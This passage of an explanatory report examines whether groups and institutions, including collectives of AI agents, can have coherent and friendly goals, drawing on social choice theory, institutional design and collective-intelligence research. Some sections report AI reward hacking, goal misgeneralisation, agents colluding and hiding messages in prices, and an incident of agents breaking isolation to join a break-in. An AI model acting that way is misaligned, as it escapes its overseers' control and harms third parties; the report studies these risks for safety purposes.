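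A weighted sum is a coherent goal, and it can take account of everyone. Harsanyi avoids Arrow's result because his theorem uses choices between gambles, which show how strongly each person prefers one option to another, while Arrow's procedure uses only each person's ranking of the options. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling all of Ann's numbers and halving her weight would leave the sum unchanged, so choosing the weights means deciding how to compare her interests with Bob's. An institution has to make that political or moral decision somehow.

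### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result also depends on members having the same beliefs, which is unusual in a large group. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that if members differ enough in both their values and their probabilities, a group can generally respect unanimity and remain an expected-utility maximiser only by letting one member dictate its preferences.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give an example in which Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot's plan is to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the plan and only 20 from an even split,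 so both prefer the plan.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can't carry out the plan. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, then giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). When r is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Alice always gets the whole cake when r is above two thirds, and Bob always gets it when r is below one third. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of the options tie, and Critch and Russell show that even a robot that uses the colour to break the tie leaves either Alice or Bob worse off than the plan would. So a group with fixed weights has to reject a plan that all its members want.

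This may not be a defect. Alice and Bob agree on the plan only because they disagree about the cake's colour, and they can't both be right. Whatever one person believes about the colour, they should expect the plan to produce a total utility of 30, compared with 40 for splitting the cake. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, and it seems a weak reason for a group to act. An institution might reasonably respect unanimity about values but refuse to let its members bet against one another with the things it is supposed to look after.

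If the members do insist on the plan they all prefer, their influence has to change over time. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) shows how this works for people who jointly build a machine to act for them. He looks for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, as each person judges it. Critch and Russell add that the agent could be anything that follows a policy, including a corporation. Under a Pareto-optimal policy, the agent uses each member's own beliefs to judge what would serve that member. It also multiplies the weight it gives each member by the probability that member had assigned to what the agent then observed.

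Suppose two members start with equal weights of 0.5, and the first puts the chance of some event at 80 per cent while the second puts it at 20 per cent. If the event occurs, each member's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave it, which yields 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the event does not occur, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. If the same member did equally well on a second forecast, the weights would be about 0.94 and 0.06, and after five such forecasts in total that member would have more than a thousand times the other's influence. If both members always gave the same forecasts, the weights would never change, and the result would be Harsanyi's fixed sum.

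Critch compares this to settling a bet at every step. People whose forecasts come true also gain influence in a prediction market, but only over the market's forecast, whereas here they gain influence over the group's goals. This is worrying in a collective meant to serve everyone, because people who predict well don't necessarily want good things. A group that followed the rule for decades could end up working almost entirely for its best forecasters, and the others would have agreed to this at the start.

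A real institution may not keep to an agreement that includes bets between its members, because the loser of a bet would like to reopen it and the members may be able to vote on it again. People could build a machine that keeps to the agreement. Critch assumes that the members know one another's beliefs and still disagree, and he leaves to later work the question of how to give them a reason to report those beliefs honestly. He also points out that Pareto optimality is too weak to be the only requirement, because a machine that served one member and ignored the other would satisfy it.

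### A test for collective agents

These theorems describe what a coherent group should look like, but they don't show whether an existing group already has a goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a formal test for this. A group counts as a collective agent when treating it as one rational agent correctly predicts what it does, including what it would do if circumstances changed.

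The test compares two causal models. In the detailed model, each member decides separately, making the best response to what the others do. The simple model replaces the members with a single agent that has one utility function. A translation maps the detailed model to the simple one, covering both outcomes and changes that someone might make, such as a tax that alters the members' preferences. The group passes if making a change in the detailed model and translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the change first and working out what the single agent would do.

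Jørgensen and colleagues also require the agent to be non-trivial. We can describe a stone as maximising a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, and the description will never be wrong, but it doesn't predict anything. A non-trivial agent has to change its behaviour in at least some circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members never adjust to anything can't become a non-trivial agent.

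One example is a common design for a learning program, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic only tries to predict accurately. Neither is trying to get reward, but the pair passes the test as a single agent that maximises reward, so a group can have a goal that none of its members has.

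A group can also fail the test when its members all want the same thing. Suppose two agents share one utility function and each chooses 0 or 1. They get 2 if both choose 1, they get 1 if both choose 0, and they get nothing otherwise. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone, and so they fail the test. They would pass if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice. Giving every member of a collective the same good goal is therefore not enough to give the collective that goal.

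Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences many times and checked whether a model that treated each country as a single agent could predict the results. As a baseline, they used the pollution levels from before any change.

| Voting method | Error of the model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
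|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A citizen drawn at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

So the countries behaved much like single agents under the first two methods but not under random dictatorship. The first method was nearly guaranteed to succeed, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a national utility of the form that the model assumed. Random dictatorship is hard for any model to predict, since the outcome depends so much on which citizen is drawn. The median result is more informative, but it comes from an easy case. Each country decides only one thing, and each citizen has one favourite level of pollution and likes other levels less the further they are from it. The discursive dilemma requires several connected questions, so it could not arise in the simulation.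 Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say that they preferred simplicity to realism.

### Is incoherence safer?

Although incoherence has looked like a defect so far, a collective with conflicting goals might be safer than a united one. Much of the fear of superintelligence is about a system that pursues one goal without limit, which a group without a single goal can't do. Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal to use a wide range of narrow AI services instead of one general agent reflects a similar hope. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that the safety of this approach depends on preventing unwanted collective agents from forming among the services.

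Bostrom's argument that capable systems will protect their goals applies only to systems that have goals. Parliaments with shifting majorities reverse their own decisions, and a group likely to change its mind next year may resist correction less today.

But an incoherent group is easy to steer. If the three members who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB vote on two options at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes. When the chair starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B. The chair can get any of the three results by choosing the order, so a chair with a single firm goal can make the group pursue it, even if that goal is limitless and the group has no goal of its own.

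Members who disagree about ends may still agree about means. Suppose one faction wants to build hospitals, another wants to build temples, and a third wants to explore space. All three would like the group to have more money, more computing power and more security against its rivals. Under any voting rule that respects unanimity, the group will acquire these whenever it can. The factions would start to quarrel only when deciding how to spend the resources, and by then the group might already have taken them from everybody else. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the hope that disagreement among members will make a group safe, since the resource-seeking that worries Bostrom and Omohundro doesn't require the members to agree on anything else.

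A capable group also probably wouldn't stay incoherent. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it would be the best policy for one agent facing a single combined decision problem. A group that doesn't act like such an agent could therefore benefit at least one member without making any other worse off, as each member judges it. People often miss such opportunities because bargaining is slow and they don't trust one another. AI programs that can negotiate quickly and verify one another's promises might miss far fewer, and so might lose whatever safety their incoherence had provided.

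If the danger is pursuit without limit, it seems more direct to limit the goal and let the group pursue it coherently. A water authority whose only task is to keep a reservoir between two levels can have perfectly consistent views and still have little use for vast resources. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a very capable authority might keep collecting resources to make an overflow slightly less likely.

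## What conditions would a friendly collective have to meet?

A modest goal like the water authority's would not make a very capable collective friendly. The authority could still flood a village downstream, or come under one landowner's control. There is no agreed list of conditions for a friendly collective, but several writers have drawn up lists for related purposes.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes seven principles for groups of AI agents. Members should contribute to common work, authority should be accountable, and separate bodies should handle conflicting jobs. Reviewers should judge independently, the group should correct its errors, people should set its direction, and the rules should change with experience. Törnberg treats these as hypotheses, because principles that work for people may fail for AI, and suggests testing them on matched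 groups of agents under different rules. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, offers six tests for an AI in a governing role: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limited scope and resilience. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) relies on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's older principles for communities that share a resource, which include rules on membership, monitoring and sanctions.

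These lists have different purposes. Some of Törnberg's principles are mainly about making a group capable, while Rost asks whether people could ever justify giving an AI authority. Together with work on contracts, collusion and moral status, the lists suggest eight conditions for friendliness. Most resemble problems researchers already know from designing single agents.

| Condition | Closest problem for a single agent | Which looks harder |
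|---|---|---|
| 1. Its goals cover everyone it affects | Value specification: choosing what the agent should aim at | Collective |
| 2. Its conduct follows its stated goals and not a measurable stand-in | Reward misspecification: rewarding something other than what people want | Single agent, while people still staff the collective |
| 3. Members' good conduct survives their combination | Inner alignment: getting the agent to adopt the goal its designers trained it on | Collective, if its members are AIs |
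| 4. Its goals survive growth, turnover and enhancement | Goal stability | Collective |
| 5. People can correct it | Corrigibility | Single agent |
| 6. It resists capture and collusion | Misuse or theft, for capture; none for collusion | Collective |
| 7. Its power is legitimate and people are not at its mercy | The same problem | Single agent |
| 8. It treats members with moral status well | Only a partial one: how people treat the agent, and how it treats any minds inside it | Collective |

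The last column is a rough judgement, since nobody has built either kind of system. A hypothetical national health agency illustrates what the conditions involve. It runs hospitals, approves drugs, plans for epidemics and answers to a ministry. It starts with 50,000 human staff and adds AI agents until it far outperforms every organisation that exists today.

### Everyone it affects

Suppose the agency prescribes antibiotics freely. Its patients recover a little sooner, but resistant bacteria spread to other countries and will still be there in fifty years. Foreigners and future people have no vote on the agency's budget. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues more generally that a system may serve its shareholders' goals well and still act badly towards everyone else with a stake in it. Measuring the shareholders' goals better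 wouldn't help.

Markets have a similar gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, discuss an economic theorem about perfectly competitive markets in which people can trade everything, including future goods and effects on third parties. Trade in such markets leads to an outcome where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. That outcome maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the weights depend on what each person owned at the start. If everyone's utility is the logarithm of their consumption, for example, a person with a hundred times another's wealth gets a hundred times the weight. People who don't exist yet can't trade at all.

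The first condition looks harder for a collective to meet than for a single agent. The designers of a single agent also have to decide whose interests count, but if they knew how to give it any goal they liked, they could include foreigners and future people mostly by wording the goal to cover them. The health agency's present members would have to accept a smaller share for themselves in every budget. The designers of a single agent would face the same temptation to favor themselves, but only once.

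Having only one chance is also a disadvantage. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that human values don't provide a single fixed target, because they differ between groups and change over time. Großmann finds it more plausible to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, but points out that somebody must then define a fair process. Institutions at least have long experience of trying to define one.

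### Stated goals and measurable stand-ins

The ministry can't observe health directly, so it might judge the agency by its waiting times. A very capable agency could cut waiting times in many ways that don't improve anyone's health, such as discouraging sick people from joining the queue.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this kind of problem to writing a contract. An ideal contract would specify what an employee receives for every action in every possible situation, so that serving the employer's interests always served the employee's too. Real contracts are always incomplete because people fail to foresee situations, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify everything that matters. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or let a judge decide once more is known. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what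 should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

Designers of AI systems have a similar difficulty. In reinforcement learning, they write a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a group of targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the causes of such failures with the causes of incomplete contracts. Like people who write contracts, designers fail to foresee some situations, and a reward that nobody knows how to implement resembles a clause that no court can verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them.

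The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a stronger incentive can make matters worse when someone has several tasks and only some are measurable. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Suppose a ward in the health agency has ten hours to divide between discharging patients, which the ministry measures, and checking that they can cope at home, which it doesn't. If the benefit to patients is the product of the two numbers of hours, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If a bonus for discharges shifts the split to nine hours and one, the benefit falls to 9, although the official figures improve.

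People often do the right thing even when a contract has gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, and so knocks over a vase that appears in its path. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it, and she might also feel guilty. Courts and customs supply the missing terms. Those terms are not as simple as "never break anything", because breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need systems that can predict how a community would judge an action in its context.

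Many of the health agency's members can already do this. A nurse with orders to shorten the queue knows not to send dying patients home. So the condition looks easier for a collective to meet, at least while it has human staff. But an institution's customs can also go bad, and a new nurse may learn that everybody on the ward falsifies the waiting times.

Large institutions also lose information at each level. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants meaningful connection. This wish becomes time spent on a website in the recommendation program, daily user counts at the company, and quarterly revenue in the market. A patient's wish to live well with a chronic illness could lose detail in the same way as it passes from ward to hospital to ministry.

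### From good members to a good whole

Suppose the agency has five regional offices, each told to secure medicines for its own patients. When a shortage threatens, each office buys early and keeps a reserve. Every office has followed its instructions, but prices rise, and some regions run out while others have full warehouses.

Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that well-behaved systems can form a badly behaved group, and a well-behaved group can do harm once it interacts with other institutions. People therefore have to establish good conduct again at each level. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this "agentic alignment drift", in which agents that pass every test individually come to collude through repeated dealings with one another. Großmann cites several experiments as support but admits that none established that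 the members were perfectly aligned beforehand. The experiments are therefore evidence that ordinary safety training isn't enough for a group, but weaker evidence about groups whose members have thoroughly good motives.

The closest problem for a single agent is inner alignment. Training favours behaviour that earns reward, but a system may learn an unintended goal that produces the same behaviour during training. Pierucci and colleagues describe agents trained on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin.

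In both cases, designers check one thing and get another. But the unwanted goal in CoinRun is inside a network, where it is hard to find, while nobody in the health agency is trying to cause a shortage. The agency's orders and prices leave records, and the ministry could fix the problem with a rule about sharing reserves, without changing anybody's motives. So composition alone may be the easier problem. But a collective of AIs may have both, because each member could have learned the wrong goal and the members could also combine badly.

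### Growth, turnover and enhancement

If the agency replaces a random tenth of its staff each year, only about a tenth of the founding staff will remain after 22 years, so it must pass on its purpose to their replacements. AI members can turn over almost instantly, since one software update could change every diagnostician overnight. Törnberg notes that people can copy, replace or reconfigure AI agents, which weakens the reputations and long-term relationships that help to keep human members honest. Törnberg proposes holding the people or organisations that run the agents responsible, and keeping records of which model did what.

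Success can also change an institution's goals. Rost cites research showing that expert bodies outside direct democratic control tend to expand their mandates beyond what their creators intended. Rost also cites the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's account of how institutions that once worked well decay, becoming rigid or falling under the control of the interests they were designed to serve. Insiders often fail to notice this decay. Greater intelligence might not help the health agency notice it if the decay affects the standards by which the agency judges itself.

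Bostrom argues that a single agent would protect its final goals by default, so once those goals are right, keeping them stable should take little extra work. A collective has to keep working at stability, which makes this condition look harder for it to meet.

Complete stability would be undesirable, though. A health agency that had kept all its aims from 1950 would still be trying to cure homosexuality. Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes in values that people would endorse after reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. That distinction is hard to apply when the institution itself influences people's values, an effect Großmann calls performative target shift. For example, an agency that advises everyone about health could gradually lower people's expectations of it until it met them.

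### Correction

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) recommends aiming for "correctable alignment" instead of perfect alignment, which means tolerating mistakes as long as people can still fix them. This is partly a matter of keeping good records. Törnberg suggests that a scientific journal run by AI agents should treat each published result as provisional and link any correction to later work that relied on the result. The health agency could do the same with treatment guidelines, so that if a clinical trial failed, every guideline that depends on it would be flagged.

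An agency that resists correction is much harder to correct. Rost's paper is about an extreme form of this problem. Its central claim is that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Rost imagines a case without it, in which a single AI, far more capable than any human institution, has constitutional authority over a limited area. Ordinary governments keep all other powers, must renew the AI's authority regularly, and can suspend or dissolve it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate. The health agency would fit this description if one AI made all its decisions.

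Such an AI would have to accept limits that it could overcome. Rost considers three ways this might happen. The AI might truly value accepting the limits, but ensuring that it does is the alignment problem again. Its construction might make escape impossible however clever it became, but nobody has demonstrated this. Or it might not be capable enough to escape, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the AI might conclude it should accept correction because it governs better when people trust it.

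Rost draws a comparison with the Roman dictator, who held emergency powers for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this arrangement worked because the dictator was not vastly more able than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. A superintelligence might satisfy none of these conditions. Rost still considers correctability a problem that technical progress could solve, but acknowledges that this is disputable.

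Knowledge matters as much as legal rights here. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the practical ability to get one's way. A minister may have the right to overrule the health agency, but if only the agency knows which drugs work, it has the real authority. Giving the minister more information also has a drawback, since an agency that expects to be overruled has less reason to find things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for guidance might show how well aligned it is, because a badly aligned system loses more by accepting human decisions. But a clever system could ask only when it expects to like the answer.

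A single agent looks harder to correct than an agency. The ministry can replace one department while the others carry on, and members who disagree with the leadership can refuse orders or testify to Parliament. An agent with one set of goals has no internal dissenters. But stopping the whole agency would be much harder than correcting part of it, because patients would die while it was closed. And if the agency replaced its varied staff with copies of one program, it would lose most of its potential dissenters.

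### Capture and collusion

A drug company that wants approval for a poor medicine needs to influence only one office of the regulatory agency. Törnberg recommends that officials earn and keep their authority through good performance, that institutions record the reasons for their decisions, and that people can take complaints to an independent body. But these safeguards can also help a faction gain control. If established reviewers decide what good performance is, they can promote people who agree with them, and a complaints body that shares their biases will uphold their decisions.

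AI agents can collude without an outsider's involvement. Pierucci and colleagues report that agents in simulated markets have divided up products among themselves without being told to, and that agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking outputs such as patterns of prices. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, around 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at another company. The health agency's AI inspectors might likewise learn to overlook one another's mistakes.

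Similar members can fail together even if they never communicate. Suppose two reviewers each miss one dangerous drug in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model looking at the same evidence, both may miss the same one in ten, in which case the second review adds nothing. Törnberg therefore advises choosing reviewers with different operators and, where possible, different underlying models, and recording their opinions before they see one another's.

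For a single agent, the closest equivalent to capture is theft or misuse. Collusion has no equivalent, because it takes at least two parties. Capture of a collective may be more likely, because intruders have more places to enter, but it may also be less complete. Someone who takes over a single agent gains all its abilities, whereas a company that captures the drugs office still doesn't run the hospitals.

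### Legitimate power

An agency could satisfy the first six conditions and still have no right to its power. Many political philosophers, following John Rawls, hold that a government must justify its use of power with reasons that citizens can understand and reasonably accept. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI could fail this test. Its reasoning may be opaque, meaning that people lack access to it or the tools to interpret it. In 2016, for example, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult a risk-assessment program called COMPAS when sentencing, with warnings about its limitations, although its developer kept its workings secret. People could have understood the program if the developer had published its workings. An AI's reasoning may also be incomprehensible, meaning that people could not understand it even with full access. A health agency that withheld a vaccine for reasons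 no doctor could follow would fail in the second way.

Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination is even more demanding. He holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. If nobody could stop an agency from refusing anyone treatment, it would dominate its patients however kindly it behaved.

One reply is that citizens could judge the agency by its results, as they judge central banks. Rost considers this the most promising path to legitimacy but thinks it becomes harder as the agency becomes more capable. The agency would change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the statistics people used to judge it.

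Rost also thinks that the safeguards on an AI would all weaken together if it were so far ahead that nobody could evaluate its work independently. With a central bank, one weak safeguard doesn't disable the others. If the bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. But all of these safeguards require overseers who can evaluate the bank's work for themselves.

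Four of Rost's six tests reveal problems that would persist no matter how people built the AI. Institutional design might solve two of them. First, a single AI is a single point of failure, a risk that several systems checking one another could reduce. Second, its authority would keep expanding. Parliament might be impressed by the health agency's success and give it control of food policy too. The agency might exceed its powers in an epidemic and receive approval afterwards. It would also always have a reason to get involved in housing and work, since both affect health. Rost suggests legal limits that an independent body can enforce.

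The other two problems are justifying decisions that nobody can understand, and preventing domination by something permanently more capable than its overseers. Rost argues that better institutions alone can't solve these, because existing theories weren't designed for such a case and don't define success in it. One could object that this is unfair, since theories that require understandable rulers will obviously reject one that nobody understands. Rost answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so they don't simply reject everything.

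Rost examines a single AI and says the results might differ for a group of them. A collective with many human members has an advantage because somebody can follow each step of a decision, even if nobody can follow all of them. Modern medicine already works like this. Most patients can't follow it, but it isn't beyond human understanding. If the health agency consisted only of AIs far beyond human ability, this advantage would mostly vanish. The AIs could still check one another, but that would protect patients only if the AIs didn't collude.

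### The treatment of members

Another condition is that the collective look after the welfare of its own members. This condition comes from moral philosophy and from Bostrom's concern that digital minds might have interests of their own, and it is not among Törnberg's seven principles or Rost's six tests. Employment law gives the agency's human staff some protection. Its AI staff might have no feelings, but if they did, the agency could do enormous harm without anyone noticing if it started a million copies of a diagnostician each morning and deleted them each evening.

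Protecting AI members can conflict with other conditions. Constant surveillance and quick deletion make AI members easier to correct, but people would consider either a serious wrong if done to a person. Giving AI members a vote might protect them, but anyone who could make a thousand copies of one member would control a thousand votes.

A single agent might also have moral status, and it might harm conscious minds that it simulated, which Bostrom called "mind crime". But it has no members, so it doesn't raise questions of fairness between them, such as who does the unpleasant work and who has a say. A single agent can also avoid mind crime by not simulating anyone, but a collective depends on its members for everything it does, so it can't avoid the risk of mistreating them as easily.

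### Each route depends on the other

A friendly collective and a single friendly agent, which this report has so far compared as alternatives, each partly rely on the other. Some institution has to build the single agent, choose its goals and decide when to trust it. Even extrapolated volition requires people to decide whose wishes count. Edelman and colleagues point out that an AI perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it can still do harm if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. For example, an obedient superintelligence run by a health agency that put waiting times above everything else would reduce them even if that harmed patients.

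A collective of AIs needs members with tolerable motives. Rost says that if nobody can align an AI of the relevant ability, plans for governing with one are pointless. Several AIs could check one another, but adding a second checker doesn't help if both want the check to fail. The members needn't be perfect, since human institutions often get good work out of selfish people, but they must be honest enough that some will report the others, and their faults must differ enough that they don't all fail at once.

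Edelman and colleagues conclude that people should align AI systems and institutions at the same time. This is difficult because, as they observe, democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes much faster. If powerful AI arrives soon, the institutions that choose its goals will probably be much like today's.

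## Could better-organised people form a friendly superintelligence?

Some researchers would rather improve those institutions first, or build new ones in which people still do most of the thinking. They hope that better organisation can make a group far more intelligent than its members, and that a group made of people will keep human values as it becomes more capable. Most of the evidence is about intelligence rather than values, and much of it comes from small groups.

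### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many correlated scores in terms of a few hidden factors. The first factor, which they call general intelligence, usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in individuals' scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups.

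Their first study had 40 groups of three people. Each group spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The first factor, which they called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation, and the second for 18 per cent. A group's c score had a correlation of 0.52 with its result at checkers, while its members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.18, which could easily be chance in a sample of 40. In a second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, the first factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation, and c again predicted the result of a final task better than the members' own intelligence did.

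Groups had higher c scores if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and lower scores if a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also did better, apparently because women scored higher on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict c. These are only correlations, and members may share the talking more equally because they are all competent. But if taking turns does make a group cleverer, a chair could bring that about with a simple rule, whereas no one knows how to do it by raising people's IQs.

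Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also thought two artefacts might have inflated this factor. A group that has stopped trying will do badly at everything, so its scores look consistent even if no general ability exists. The data were also nested, meaning that some observations shared a setting and so weren't independent. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, but the dispute has continued.

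Two reviews differ on how strong the evidence is for a general factor of collective intelligence, known as c. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the factor. The way members worked together was the best predictor of a group's collective intelligence, ahead of their individual skill. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found a moderate correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on other tasks, which corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variation. Of the 19 samples they reviewed, 12 came from Woolley and her co-authors, who reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely.

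Riedl's review doesn't settle this, because Woolley and Malone co-wrote it. Later work has also complicated the idea of a single ability. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a dataset of the same size and preferred a model with three components, which they identify as collective memory, attention and reasoning. *High-performing teams*, an independent study of 85 university students, found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, skill at reading emotions or the share of women, though with so few students it could have missed a modest effect. Across 21 experiments, groups showed a general ability on well-structured tasks but not on ill-structured ones, and deciding what an institution should aim for is a very ill-structured task.

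Even if c is real, it only ranks groups against one another. A factor could explain nearly half of the differences between groups even when the best group did no better than one clever person. Researchers have to compare groups with individuals to learn how much organisation adds.

### Conversational swarms

Louis Rosenberg believes that large groups of people could form what he calls a collective superintelligence if they could hold a real conversation. Ordinary conversation works best with about four to seven people, and in a chatroom of two hundred hardly anyone responds to anyone else. In Rosenberg's "conversational swarm", software divides a large group into rooms of about five and adds an AI agent to each. The agent follows the discussion, picks out the main points, and passes them to agents in other rooms, each of which raises them as a participant would. An argument can therefore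 spread through the whole group while each person talks to only a few others. People discuss the whole problem, unlike in an idealised tree of human judgements, where each person handles only a fragment.

*Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) asked 241 people to estimate the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gave groups of about 35 people Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, an IQ test of completing visual patterns. Each group had four minutes per question.

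| Task | Average individual | Combined individual answers | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumballs: error | 55% | 25% | 12% |
| IQ test: correct answers | 45.7% | 64.1% | 80.5% |

GPT-4, then a leading AI model, was 42 per cent out on the gumballs. But this study had only one jar, and one good guess is weak evidence that a method guesses well. The IQ study is more informative. Its baseline was 35 people who took the test alone, and their scores had a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues assigned their average an IQ of 100 and calculated the swarm's as

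100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 ≈ 128.

On the same scale, combining individual answers by majority vote gave 115. So voting accounts for slightly more than half of the 28-point gain, and the agents and discussion together for at most the other 13 points. The study had no group of 35 people who talked in separate rooms without the agents, so nobody can tell how much the agents contributed.

An IQ of 128 is at about the 97th percentile, so a random group of 35 should contain about one person who would do as well. The swarm may therefore have done about as well as its best member would have done alone, which is useful when nobody knows who that is. None of the 35 people in the baseline matched the swarm's average, but that is quite likely to happen by chance. In a third study, groups of 25 to 30 people chose players for a fantasy football contest over 11 weeks (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues,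 2024, *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*). The groups beat 66 per cent of individuals, so about a third did better.

These results are far below Bostrom's threshold for a collective superintelligence. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that swarms of thousands or even millions of people could do much more. The software could perhaps connect that many, but they haven't shown that accuracy keeps improving with size. The gains from voting eventually run out, because even a million people will vote for the wrong answer if most of them share a misconception. Discussion could help if a few people know the right answer and can explain it, as often happens with visual puzzles. It would help much less with a scientific problem that nobody in the group understands.

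Rosenberg also has a commercial interest in the results. According to Thriving on Overload's *Louis Rosenberg on conversational swarm intelligence* (2024), he is chief executive and chief scientist of Unanimous AI, the company behind the software in these experiments, and holds more than 300 patents on various technologies. Independent replication therefore matters at least as much here as it does for the c factor, though his commercial interest doesn't make the findings false.

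### Futarchy: voting on values and betting on beliefs

Swarms make people agree on an answer, but futarchy, a form of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, would give them a special reason to be right. His paper *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* argues that governments often adopt bad policies because they fail to collect information that somebody already has. Under futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people in betting markets would choose policies by betting on which ones would raise it.

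Suppose the welfare index is near 100 and someone proposes a carbon tax. An exchange creates a contract that will pay £1 for every point on the index in ten years, and opens two markets in it. In the first market, trades count only if the tax passes, and everyone gets their money back if it fails. In the second, trades count only if the tax fails.

A trader who expects the index to reach 104 with the tax will buy in the first market at any price below £104, which pushes the price up. People who expect less will sell. If the price settles at £102 in the first market and £100 in the second, the traders collectively expect the index to be two points higher with the tax than without it, so the tax becomes law and the exchange cancels all trades in the second market. Ignoring interest, someone who bought at £102 makes £3 if the index is 105 ten years later and loses £3 if it is 99.

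Anyone who knows something relevant can profit by trading on it, and people who are often wrong lose money and influence. Politicians would only have to decide what counts as doing well, and would no longer need to understand the economics of a carbon tax.

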